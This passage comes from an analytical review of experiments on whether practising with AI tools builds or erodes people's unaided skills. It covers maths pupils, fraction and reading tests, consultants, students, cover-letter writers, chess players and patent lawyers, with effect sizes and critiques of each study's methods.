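Pupils with the unrestricted chatbot did much better in practice than pupils without AI, but worse in the exam. They scored 5.4 points lower out of 100, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 10 points, or 3% to 30% of the average score. Pupils with the guided tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as pupils without AI, and about the same in the exam. The data are compatible with the guided tutor lowering exam scores by up to about 3 points or raising them by up to about 2.

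The unrestricted chatbot often used wrong methods, but Bastani and colleagues found no sign that pupils learned them. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time, and most of its mistakes were errors of reasoning. If these had misled pupils, those with the chatbot should have done especially badly on exam problems that resembled the ones it reasoned wrongly about, but the researchers found no evidence that they did. Arithmetic slips in its answers also lowered pupils' practice marks about as much as errors of reasoning did, although anyone who followed the steps should have caught more of the slips.

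A simpler explanation is that pupils with the unrestricted chatbot were mostly copying, as the researchers conclude from the messages. These pupils most often just asked for the answer. Pupils with the guided tutor sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly offered their own attempts or asked for help with a step.

This is stronger evidence than the six patterns among programmers, because the pupils could not choose which chatbot they used. It still can't isolate the effect of hints, since the guided tutor also had correct solutions and advice from teachers. Those additions probably explain part of its large lead during practice. They are less likely to explain why it did not harm exam results, because the other chatbot's reasoning errors seem to have had little effect on those results.

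A newer model would get far more of these problems right, so pupils who copy its answers would have higher practice scores without getting any more practice at solving problems.

The pupils were poor judges of the effect. Those with the unrestricted chatbot didn't think they had done worse in the exam or learned less, and those with the guided tutor thought they had done significantly better. The programmers were more realistic, but they had just taken a difficult quiz on the material. Those without AI reported learning more than those with it, and a few AI users said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

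Both chatbots also narrowed the spread of practice scores, much as AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers in several productivity studies. But the spread of exam scores did not change significantly, so the weaker pupils gained ground only while they had the tool.

### Fractions, reading and a selection flaw

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 American adults in total. In the first experiment, participants solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The model had already been given each problem and its solution, so participants could get the result just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and neither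 wrong answers nor skips affected their pay.

On the last three problems, people who had used AI solved 57% and the others solved 74% (d = −0.45). The AI group also skipped more problems (20% against 11%), which Liu and colleagues interpret as a loss of persistence.

The comparison has a serious flaw, which the researchers point out. They wanted to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they removed anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass this check by asking GPT-5. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI (26%), but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%). The AI group therefore kept many weak participants whose counterparts were removed from the other group.

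A rough calculation shows that this flaw alone could have produced nearly the whole gap. If 26% of the AI group should have gone too, that is about 50 people, of whom 44 stayed in. The calculation assumes that those 44 would solve 10% of the test problems with or without AI, which is a guess, and that AI had no effect on the other 141, who would then solve 74%, like the group without AI. The AI group's average would be (44 × 0.10 + 141 × 0.74) / 185, or 59%, close to the actual 57%.

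The researchers corrected this in the second experiment, with 667 people. Everyone first did three easy fraction problems without AI, and the researchers used those answers to decide whom to exclude. The two groups then lost similar shares of participants, 11.7% with AI and 12.9% without. The people without AI also got a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen and disappeared when the AI did. This ruled out the possibility that a sudden change on the screen had put the AI group off.

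The gap shrank by more than half, with people who had used AI solving 71% of the test problems and the others 77% (d = −0.20, with an interval from −0.36 to −0.03). With three problems each, that is about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the others 7%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.239). These estimates are better than those from the first experiment and support a small loss in performance, but it is unclear whether persistence also fell.

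The evidence for lower persistence is better in the third experiment, which used reading comprehension questions and a similar check beforehand. Among the 168 people in the final sample, those who had used AI got 76% right and the others 89% (d = −0.42). The AI group skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the others. The researchers counted an answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the text that fast. This experiment was much smaller than the second, and its interval for the difference in scores (−0.73 to −0.11) includes −0.20.

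Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment how they had used GPT-5. The 61% who mainly got answers from it solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group that never had AI. The groups had done similarly on the three easy problems at the start, so the researchers suggest they began with similar skill.

The people who had GPT-5 but said they hadn't used it solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for people who never had AI, although the two groups had practised in almost the same way. Ignoring an AI tool is unlikely to make anyone better at fractions, so the people who ignored it were probably better or more motivated to begin with, in ways that three easy problems couldn't detect. If so, the people who asked for answers may also have been weaker or less motivated from the start. The results for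 hint users agree with those for the guided tutor and for the programmers who asked about concepts, but only the school experiment assigned people to a kind of help.

These adults were refreshing a skill from school, and their test scores depended on effort as well as knowledge. Using GPT-5 may have deprived them of a useful warm-up, and may also have made them less willing to try on a test where effort earned them nothing. Liu and colleagues suggest that working alone feels harder once people get used to answers in seconds. They tested everyone immediately, so they can't say whether the effect would last until the next day.

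### Learning less and learning nothing

In the fourth experiment, people who had used AI did no better or worse than the others on the later questions. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, gave Boston Consulting Group consultants data-science tasks outside their usual skills. Of the 573 who began, 487 completed two tasks of up to 90 minutes each. One group had GPT-4 and brief training in using it for technical problems, while the other had training in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions.

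The three tasks were to clean and combine sales data with Python, answer questions about statistical models, and predict football results. ChatGPT could help with all of them but could not complete them correctly without human help. The researchers compared the consultants' work with that of 44 of the firm's data scientists, who did not use AI. The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it on the Python task, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. On the Python task, they reached 86% of the data scientists' average, while consultants without AI reached 37%.

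Afterwards, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT. An earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, lists the questions, which included how to filter rows of data in Python and the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses. The consultants who had used ChatGPT did no better than the others. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, a frame that helps someone lift more, but only while they wear it.

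Each consultant in the experiment did only two of the three tasks, so some never did the Python one. In the firm's own report, *GenAI Doesn’t Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024) found that consultants who had done the Python task scored the same on a question about code syntax as those who hadn't. Spending up to 90 minutes on the task apparently produced no measurable gain in their knowledge of syntax.

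The consultants without AI therefore probably learned little that the others missed. Many of those who had never coded barely got past opening the files and cleaning the first few entries. The programmers in the Trio study met errors that they could understand and fix, but these consultants often knew too little to learn from their difficulties. The consultants with ChatGPT got much further, but apparently without learning how the code worked. Sack and colleagues add that nobody knew a test was coming, and that people might have learned more by repeating the tasks. The test's five questions were also too few to detect a small gain, and the tasks were unlikely to teach anyone about coin tosses, which the test covered.

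The consultants who had just used ChatGPT rated its chance of solving four problems 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the other consultants did, although GPT-4 could not solve any of them. The two groups had been about equally confident in ChatGPT beforehand, according to Wiles and colleagues.

The consultants with ChatGPT and the pupils with the guided tutor both showed no difference from their comparison groups once the tool was removed, but these results probably mean opposite things. The pupils seem to have learned about as much as classmates who did ordinary practice, whereas the consultants did as well as a group that had learned little or nothing. To find out whether a comparison group learned anything, researchers need a test before the practice or a third group that doesn't practise.

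The people in the experiments with negative results may, like Junior B, still have learned something. For example, the programmers with the assistant scored about 51% on the quiz although they had never used Trio before.

The table below gives the test gaps in standard deviations. For the programmers and pupils, it includes approximate intervals calculated from the group sizes and standard errors in the papers. Wiles and colleagues do not give a single figure for their five questions.

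| Comparison with practice without AI | Gap on the test, in SDs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin, chat assistant | −0.74 | −1.30 to −0.18 |
| Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted chatbot | −0.19 | −0.35 to −0.04 |
| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | −0.01 | −0.11 to 0.08 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second experiment | −0.20 | −0.36 to −0.03 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | −0.42 | −0.73 to −0.11 |

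The school study and the second fractions experiment had far more participants than the Trio study, and both found a loss of about 0.2 SD from unrestricted help. If scores follow a bell curve, that loss would move an average person to about the 42nd percentile of those who practised without AI. The programmers' loss of 0.74 SD would move them to about the 23rd.

The Trio result may be partly due to chance, since its interval reaches almost to −0.2. It may also be larger because Trio was new to the programmers, so most of what they could know about it had to come from those 35 minutes. The adults had learned fractions at school, and the pupils had just watched a teacher solve an example, so both groups had some knowledge to draw on when they no longer had the AI.

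Of these experiments, only the second fractions experiment reports how each group's test scores compared with its scores before anyone used AI. Among people who had mainly asked GPT-5 for answers, the share of problems solved was 11 percentage points lower on the test than at the start, while the group without AI stayed about level. Lower effort or missing the warm-up is a more likely reason for the drop than a loss of skill, because people are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes.

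## When AI help does build skill

In several experiments designed much like the studies of programmers, pupils and consultants, people who had practised with AI did better once the tool was gone than people who had practised without it. Each experiment has limits, but they are evidence against a general rule that AI help reduces learning.

### Learning about an unfamiliar topic

One such result comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). The researchers gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Everyone got a short introductory text. About half could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account (running GPT-4o) open in the browser, while the others had only ordinary websites.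 Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later, in a test they hadn't been told to expect, they answered ten new questions and wrote a second essay, again without help.

Students without AI got 56.3% of the first questions right, and those with access to AI got 6.7 percentage points more. A week later, the score of the group without AI had dropped to 49.5%, and the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead, about three quarters of the original lead. The lead was 0.27 standard deviations (SD) both times, because scores on the later, longer test were less spread out. The 95% interval for the later result runs from about 0.03 to 0.50 SD, so the benefit could be trivial or large. About two thirds of the students with access to AI used it, and the estimated effect among them was about 0.4 SD.

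The share of students who broke the rules on the first test was 12.6 percentage points higher among those with AI access, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to a third of the gain on that test. The result from the second test is more convincing, because it came a week later and had ten different questions, so cheating on the first five would not have helped much.

These students spent about 33 minutes on the task with or without AI, but those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. That may explain why they learned more with AI while the programmers learning Trio learned less. The students' test was about the topic, so letting AI do some of the drafting left more time for what the test measured. The programmers' assistant took over the debugging, which was the skill their quiz tested most clearly. Contractor and Reyes warn that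 students outside a laboratory often use AI to finish sooner, in which case they might learn more per minute but less overall.

The researchers used a language model to sort the AI users by their chat logs. About half mainly worked with the AI, typically asking it to explain things, and about a third mainly had it do the work, typically asking it to write their text. The table compares, in standard deviations, each group with the students who had no AI.

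| | Asked for explanations | Had text written |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided test, same day | +0.44 | +0.33 |
| Unaided test, a week later | +0.29 | +0.19 |
| Essay quality, with AI | +0.05 | +0.54 |
| Essay quality, a week later, without AI | +0.22 | +0.02 |

The students who had the tool write text for them produced much better essays with it, but lost all of that advantage without it. The contrast in test scores was smaller. Even these students were somewhat ahead a week later, and the difference between +0.19 and +0.29 is far too small to mean much in groups of a few dozen people. None of the four second-week results is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own.

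Other experiments with delayed tests have found worse results with AI. Fan describes one by Barcaui in which 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied conventionally. Contractor and Reyes pooled 22 results from 13 randomised experiments in which people took tests without AI, and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The average combines tools that work very differently, so it predicts little about any one of them. Pooled results in this field also deserve some suspicion, because an audit reported in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) found serious flaws in such studies.

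### Cover letters and difficult conversations

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught 2,238 adults five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making the text easy to navigate. One group then practised on a cover letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote it according to the principles. A second group rewrote the letter alone, and a third skipped the practice. Everyone then had to improve a different letter without AI.

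The people who had practised with AI typed about a quarter as much as those who had practised alone, but wrote better letters on the test (d = 0.38). They were still ahead the next day, on another letter (d = 0.41). Those who had practised alone did no better that day than those who had not practised at all. A few minutes of solo rewriting apparently taught people nothing measurable, so the AI group was being compared with a very weak form of practice.

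A tougher experiment compared the AI tool with help from 49 professional editors, averaging 25 years' experience, who commented on people's letters and rewrote them. People who practised with the tool later scored slightly higher than those who had an editor's help (d = 0.20). Readers who had to choose which applicant they would rather interview favoured neither group.

Those readers are an important check because the main scores came from GPT-4o, which judged the letters on the same five principles that the AI tool applied. A second model gave similar results, and human raters roughly agreed. But in the first experiment, letters by people who had practised with AI won 54% of the readers' comparisons, compared with 50% for letters by people who had practised alone. The practical benefit may be smaller than 0.4 SD suggests.

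In a further experiment with 2,003 people, one group could only look at a letter the AI had rewritten. They did as well on the test as people who practised with the tool, and both groups did better than people who practised alone. The same was true a day later.

In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 participants each hold three short text conversations with a chatbot that played someone in trouble, for example after losing a job. The participants wrote every reply themselves. Between conversations, some got comments on their replies from an AI coach, some watched two videos of under a minute each, some got both, and some got neither.

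Compared with practice without feedback, the coach raised the overall score by 0.98 SD, the videos by 0.55 SD and the combination by 1.26 SD. People who had the coach asked more questions, gave less unwanted advice and were better at acknowledging feelings. They rarely copied its suggested phrases in full. The coach's effect looks less remarkable, however, given that about a minute and a half of video produced more than half as much improvement.

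A language model scored these conversations too, on the same six behaviours the coach commented on. Human judges broadly agreed with its rankings, and Kumar and colleagues calculate that an observer would prefer a reply written after coaching about two thirds of the time. All of this happened in one session with a simulated partner, so it shows that people can quickly learn to respond differently, but not whether they would still do so a month later with an upset friend.

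### Who does the thinking

Fan suggests the hypothesis that what people learn depends on how much of the task's thinking they do themselves, which could reconcile these gains with the losses in other experiments. People who asked for finished answers to fraction problems practised very little arithmetic, while Kumar's participants composed every reply. The hypothesis also fits the guided maths tutor, which gave hints and did no detectable harm.

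Patterns like this are easy to find after the results are in. A proper test has to separate the kind of help researchers assign from the thinking people actually do with it. Only help assigned at random supports a causal claim, because people who choose to ask for explanations may already differ from those who ask for answers. The two groups of AI users at Middlebury and the six patterns of use among the programmers both have this weakness.

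In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 chess players on a large online platform. Stronger players asked for AI feedback more often, so simply comparing players who used it with those who didn't would credit the AI with skill the users already had. Players of all kinds were also much more likely to ask for feedback after a success than after a failure. But according to the paper, feedback on successes made later play worse, and only feedback on failures improved it.

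Fan counts three experiments on AI and learning that assigned the kind of help, and none that assigned the thinking itself. So there is causal evidence that a tool's design matters in particular settings, but the explanation is still a hypothesis. Reviews of school research reach similarly cautious conclusions. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found mixed effects on unaided work and more promising results for tools with teaching guardrails. A November update from the same Stanford group (Stanford SCALE, 2026) drew on 52 causal studies instead of 20, and still advised against generalising broadly to American schools.

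### A button that reveals the best move

A chess experiment by Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani comes closer to isolating one feature of a tool. According to Poulidis's project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, more than 200 chess club members trained for 12 weeks on an app that matched them with a computer opponent at their level. At critical positions, the app told all players that a best move existed without revealing it. If they missed the move, the app showed it and explained why it mattered. The researchers also gave some players, chosen at random, a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted it.

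Players without the button improved by 64% and players with it by 30%. The gap was still there in follow-up tests several weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. The button was the only difference between the two versions, so either it or chance caused the gap. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether players with the button improved less than they would have with ordinary training.

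The players used the button sparingly at first. By the end they asked for a move every three or four turns, although they told interviewers they knew this would not help them win against people. Skilled players also overused it. Players who enjoyed chess for its own sake used it somewhat less, but still too much.

The researchers think the button did harm because it replaced the effort of searching for a move, particularly in positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. That agrees with Fan's hypothesis, but players with the button also completed fewer training games, so some of the gap may come from less practice instead of easier practice. The button was responsible either way, but a designer trying to fix the problem would need to know which mattered more.

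*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher for whom resisting temptation is a burden. Access to AI can then reduce the researcher's welfare even if they never use it, whereas in standard economic models an extra option can't make anyone worse off. In the same model, AI can also lead the researcher to acquire more skill, so theory alone doesn't settle whether AI helps or hurts.

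### More effort is not always better

Effort is not all that matters, so an AI tool may need to do more than ask people to think harder. *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of prompting with direct advice among 329 students in a university course on design and programming. The students wrote study materials for their classmates, such as multiple-choice questions, and an AI system commented on each draft. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one kind of comment for the whole semester. Directive comments gave specific changes to make, reflective prompts had students consider whether and how to improve the draft, and hybrid comments did both.

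Students revised 12.1% of their drafts after reflective prompts alone, 21.1% after directive comments and 27.5% after hybrid feedback. Chance could explain the difference between the last two figures. Students who got only reflective prompts didn't spend more time on their drafts either. Alsaiari and colleagues suggest that some of these students thought carefully and decided to leave the draft alone, while others may have felt overloaded. A simpler possibility is that the questions were vague and many students read them without giving them much thought.

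Fan counts this experiment as evidence about unassisted capability, but it didn't test what students could do without the feedback, and the finished materials were about equally good in all three groups. It therefore provides very little evidence about learning, though it does show that a prompt to think doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

Counsellor training provides better evidence that effort alone can fail. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), more than 90 novices practised with simulated clients, some with AI feedback and some without. Those without feedback became 9.6% less empathetic, while those with it improved slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. The difference between the groups was large (d = 0.72). Both groups did their own talking, but those without feedback seem to have practised their mistakes. The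 consultants who had never written code and were left to work it out with Google had a similar problem.

### Learning from worked examples

The group that only looked at an AI-written cover letter is the biggest difficulty for Fan's hypothesis. They wrote nothing during practice but learned as much as people who practised with the tool, and more than people who did all the work themselves.

Lira and colleagues explain this as learning by example. Advice such as "less is more" is hard to apply until someone sees a wordy letter next to a concise one. The AI tool provided that comparison immediately, and its rewrites scored much higher than the professional editors' rewrites. The support agents who followed an AI tool's suggested replies and then worked faster during its outages may have learned in a similar way.

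A cover letter is well suited to learning by example because the finished text shows nearly everything its author did. A reader can see the short sentences and headings and copy them. Lira and colleagues doubt that their results would carry over to mathematics or programming, where the final answer often doesn't show how someone reached it. For example, a student who sees only that (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 is 5/16 learns nothing about common denominators. The steps are more useful: 7/8 − 4/8 = 3/8, and 3/8 × 5/6 = 15/48, which is 5/16.

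A worked solution helps learners only if they read it. The Turkish pupils with the unrestricted chatbot could get worked solutions, but they mostly just copied the answers. The people who looked at the cover letter had nothing to hand in, so their only task was to read it.

A supporter of Fan's hypothesis could reply, probably correctly, that those readers were thinking, since they had to notice what made the letter good. But if thinking includes attentive reading, the hypothesis can explain almost any result unless researchers measure thinking separately from learning. The cover-letter experiments contradict the narrower version, in which people must do the work themselves to learn from it. The evidence best fits a more modest claim, that people learn a skill when they pay attention to how the work is done, either by attempting it and getting useful feedback or by studying a good example.

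Fan proposes an experiment that would partly test this. Beginners and more experienced people would use the same AI model but be randomly assigned to get answers, hints, comments on their attempts or an evaluation of those attempts. The experiment would also record which parts of the thinking each person did. Adding a group that only studied worked solutions would test the two explanations against each other.

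### What a designer or employer could change

Limiting instant access to full solutions has the strongest support where people are practising something they could work out themselves. The chess experiment assigned players to instant or limited access and followed them for months. The maths tutor results also support limiting access, although the tutor prevented a loss without producing a gain. The benefits of gentler limits are less certain. Knowledge at Wharton suggests a 30-second delay or a cap on requests, but the chess experiment tested neither. A delay would probably reduce use, since people in the logic-puzzle study by Wu and colleagues asked for help more often when it cost less.

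Giving students hints instead of answers may not avoid every problem. In *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), a physics experiment with 121 students, AI-recommended hints made the top third worse at regulating their own studying, and so did recommended answers with explanations. Each third had only about 40 students, so the result is tentative, but it is a reason to test hints before relying on them.

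Employers could also have staff attempt a task, such as rehearsing a difficult conversation with a customer, and then have AI comment on the attempt. The studies of empathic replies and novice counsellors support this. Both randomly assigned participants and found fairly large effects, but neither shows that the improvement lasts or carries over to real customers. The comments should include specific advice, since students often did nothing in response to comments that only asked questions.

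For letters, summaries and similar documents, a firm could show new employees an AI rewrite beside their own draft. Large experiments support this for cover letters, though they tested people no more than a day later. It's unclear whether it would work for legal drafting, and it probably wouldn't work for code unless the example also explained how the code works.

The common advice to ask AI for explanations instead of answers has weak support, because most of the evidence comes from people who chose to do so. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a tool that structures learners' requests for help and found that their knowledge scores rose by 1.9 points, compared with 0.3 in the baseline condition. This is encouraging, but the tool did more than give advice. An employer could test the advice itself cheaply by giving it to a random half of new staff and comparing how the two halves perform on a task without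 AI a month later.

Any of these changes could fail if people use the time they save to move on to the next task. The Middlebury students had a fixed period for learning and little else to do in it, while most employees have more work waiting. OpenAI and Anthropic offer learning modes that guide users instead of just answering, but Fan found no published evaluation, as of mid-2026, of whether any of these modes improves learning.

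## Novices and experts: similar output, unequal learning

Because AI often raises the output of weaker workers most, some commentators expect it to make workers more equal. In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, the economist Andrew Leigh (2026) cites the customer support agents and an experiment on education as signs that AI could narrow wage gaps. Novices have often caught up in output, but there is much less evidence that they have done so in ability. One three-month trial suggests that experts may learn more from an AI tool than novices do.

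In Fan's notation, AI equalises performance if it shrinks the difference in Y between novices and experts. It equalises skill only if it raises novices' ΔK more than experts', compared with what each group would have learned without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice can do 10 tasks a week alone and an expert 20, and that a tool brings both to 24. The output gap disappears on the first day. Three months later, the novice can do 12 alone and the expert 22, so the skill gap is still 10. But novices usually improve faster than experts. If the novice would have reached 15 without the tool while the expert stayed at 20, the skill gap would have been 5, half of what it is with the tool.

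### More and less educated adults on the same task

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, measured both gaps among 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of a degree or similar course, and the more educated group had completed more than half. Everyone got an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria. They had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution, using a short report with a chart and a table. About half, chosen at random, had an assistant built on GPT-4.1 that already had access to the report.

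Immediately afterwards, all participants worked without the assistant. In the scenario, the boss had not yet read the reply, so they had to explain the cause of the problem again. They also answered two multiple-choice questions about the case.

| Lead of the more educated group, in SDs | Never had AI | Had AI for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the boss | 0.548 | 0.139 |
| Follow-up questions, without AI | 0.300 | 0.200 |

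The assistant closed three quarters of the gap in reply quality between more and less educated people. Less educated people with AI wrote much better replies than more educated people without it. On the follow-up questions, the gap was only a third smaller among people who had used AI, and chance could easily explain that narrowing (p = 0.398). Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.17 SD higher on these questions than those who hadn't, so there was no sign that the assistant had harmed them.

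The follow-up is a weak test of skill because it concerned the same case a few minutes later. The gain came entirely from the question about the cause, and someone who had read the assistant's diagnosis could repeat it without being any better at diagnosing the next problem. Cruces and colleagues therefore call the effect "carry-over" and avoid the word "learning".

The researchers also grouped the participants who had AI by how much help they requested and how long they spent. Among those who asked for a lot of help, fast and slow workers wrote equally good replies. In the follow-up, the slow workers scored 0.73 SD above people who had hurried and asked for little help, while the fast workers scored only 0.07 SD above them. Participants chose their own pace, so the slow workers may have scored higher because they were more conscientious. Still, the boss could not have told from the replies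 which employees understood the problem. Sixty-four percent of the people who used the assistant submitted a reply that included a full copy of its text, and this was more common among less educated participants.

AI doesn't always make the output of novices and experts more equal. Cruces and colleagues cite a study by Daniotti and colleagues of more than 160,000 software developers, in which experienced developers got most of the productivity gain and beginners showed little sign of any.

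### Three months with patent lawyers

A trial with patent lawyers lasted much longer, and its final test used a new piece of work. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 lawyers at 11 American firms. Patent drafting suits the question because small choices of wording matter and take years to learn. A patent's claims define what it protects, and a careless "must" or "essential" can needlessly narrow that protection.

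The researchers randomly gave 90 of the lawyers InFlow, an unreleased writing tool from Google. It could rewrite a passage, insert new text, comment on a draft from an expert's point of view and look for inconsistencies. The other 43 used their normal legal tools until the trial ended. Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed Korean summary of the paper, describes three assessments:

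| Assessment | AI allowed | Completed, with InFlow | Completed, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft part of a patent, after about 10 days | InFlow group only | 70 | 35 |
| Draft part of a harder one, after about 90 days | InFlow group only | 67 | 31 |
| Correct a flawed draft, after about 90 days | Nobody | 62 | 29 |

Two lawyers from an outside firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used AI. They scored enforceability, accuracy, completeness, clarity and "strategic ambiguity", which roughly means claiming as much as the rules allow. Their scores agreed only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.5.

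The drafts written with InFlow scored 0.34 SD higher after 10 days and 0.38 SD higher after 90. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than the others, as in most productivity studies. The improvement may reflect the tool's ability more than the lawyers'. According to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, in-house lawyers from Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents in blind tests.

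In the withdrawal test in Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, lawyers had to redline a flawed draft (mark corrections on it) and comment on its strengths and weaknesses. Seniors (seven or more years' experience) who had used InFlow for three months scored 0.45 SD above seniors who had not. Juniors showed no average gain, and their scores were more spread out, with more strong results and more weak ones. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer".

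The juniors with InFlow were compared with others who had also spent three months doing patent work, so they may still have learned as much as young lawyers normally do, while producing better drafts.

### Only seven juniors in the comparison group

Of the 133 lawyers, 91 finished all three assessments. Dropout rates were nearly equal (31% with InFlow and 33% without), which is reassuring, although different kinds of people may have left each group. The small number of juniors who remained is a bigger problem.

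| Lawyers who did the test without AI | With InFlow | Without | Approximate margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors | 45 | 22 | ±0.5 SD |
| Juniors | 17 | 7 | ±0.9 SD |

These margins are rough estimates that use only the group sizes and assume that scores in every group vary by about one SD. For the juniors, the standard error is √(1/17 + 1/7), or about 0.45, and the 95% margin is roughly twice that. By this calculation, even the seniors' 0.45 SD is within the margin of error, though an analysis that adjusts for differences between firms could be more precise.

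Autor's description of AI as a "skill-disequalizer" depends on the difference between the effects on juniors and seniors, which is even less certain. If the effect on juniors was about zero, the difference is 0.45 SD, with a margin of about 1 SD either way. Juniors could have gained as much as seniors, or lost a good deal, and the trial would have had little chance of detecting either. The wider spread of junior scores is just as uncertain, because seven people give a very poor estimate of how much scores normally vary.

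The original plan was better in two ways. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), allowed for up to 350 lawyers and included redlining in both rounds. An early redlining test would have helped show whether the seniors with InFlow improved over the three months or were simply better at redlining from the start. According to the registration, the InFlow group was twice the size of the other partly to meet Google's goals for acquiring users. The uneven split reduced precision somewhat, but an even split of the 24 juniors would only have cut their margin of error from about 0.9 to 0.8. The public registration doesn't set a dividing line between juniors and seniors. The seven-year line follows industry practice, on the advice of Google's own lawyers.

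The choice of test may have favoured the seniors too. Correcting other people's drafts is close to what senior lawyers already do, and the lawyers with InFlow never had to write a draft without it. Juniors might have become better at drafting without this trial showing it. The flawed draft was also AI-generated, so the seniors may have learned to spot mistakes typical of AI instead of improving their general judgement about patents. (That would be useful in itself for anyone who has to check AI drafts.)

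Google paid for the trial, made the tool and employs all six of Autor's co-authors. The participating firms regularly draft patents for Google, and Autor, an MIT economist, is a visiting fellow there. Google representatives told Lichtenberg that the paper was Autor's independent research, but according to the paper, Google conducted the study. An outside firm did the grading blind, which limits how much these ties could have affected the scores. Google also seems to have little reason to exaggerate the disappointing result for juniors, so the conflict of interest matters more for the draft scores and the seniors' gain.

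### Why experience might help people learn from a tool

Autor's explanation is that seniors already had "foundational mental models" of the work. Suppose the tool drafts a patent claim that says a sensor "must" sit in a metal case. An experienced lawyer sees that a competitor could avoid the patent by using plastic, and deletes the restriction. If the tool instead suggests a broader phrase she hadn't thought of, she can see why it is better and use it again. A junior may find both versions fluent and be unable to tell which is stronger. He can accept the better one and improve his draft without learning what made it better.

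This could also explain the wider spread among juniors, if those who knew a little more learned from the suggestions while the others picked up bad habits. That is speculation, because there were so few juniors.

Alternatively, juniors may be able to judge the suggestions but not bother to. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment in which people often suspended judgement when they had no AI (35%) but almost never did when AI advice appeared automatically (1%). Paying people for accuracy made them suspend judgement more often, both with and without AI, which suggests that AI had reduced their willingness to think rather than their ability. The experiment's AI advice was almost always wrong, whereas good tools are usually right. *The Capability Transfer* argues that this reliability makes the problem worse for learners, because deferring to the tool is then sensible in each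 case but removes the practice that builds expertise.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Juniors need teaching before they get the tool if they lack knowledge, but rewarding them for catching errors might be enough if they lack a reason to think. The patent trial didn't vary the teaching or the rewards.

The trial also can't show what will happen to lawyers who start their careers with AI. An essay published by Brookings, a research institute in Washington, argues that today's senior professionals built their expertise by working through cases unaided, making mistakes and being corrected. The seniors in the trial had at least seven years' experience, most of it from before such tools existed. A lawyer with seven years of AI-assisted practice might have the same job title but learn from the tool more like a junior.

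### Results that don't fit

In the Trio study, programmers with the AI assistant scored lower than those without it at every level of experience, although the more experienced ones should have lost less if experience protected them. A supporter of Autor's explanation could reasonably reply that all of them were new to Trio, so their general experience didn't help them judge code for that library. But the patent lawyers also worked on inventions they hadn't seen before. Unless researchers specify in advance which knowledge counts, the explanation can fit almost any result. The Trio study was also too small to show much about differences between levels of experience.

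Prior knowledge may be only one way of telling good AI suggestions from bad ones, and a novice who gets quick and accurate feedback can perhaps do without it. Support agents who followed the AI's suggestions closely seem to have kept some of their improvement during AI outages, and new agents at first followed the suggestions more closely than senior ones did. The agents didn't need much expertise to find out whether a suggestion worked, because the customer replied within a minute or so, whereas a patent lawyer may wait years to learn whether a claim holds up.

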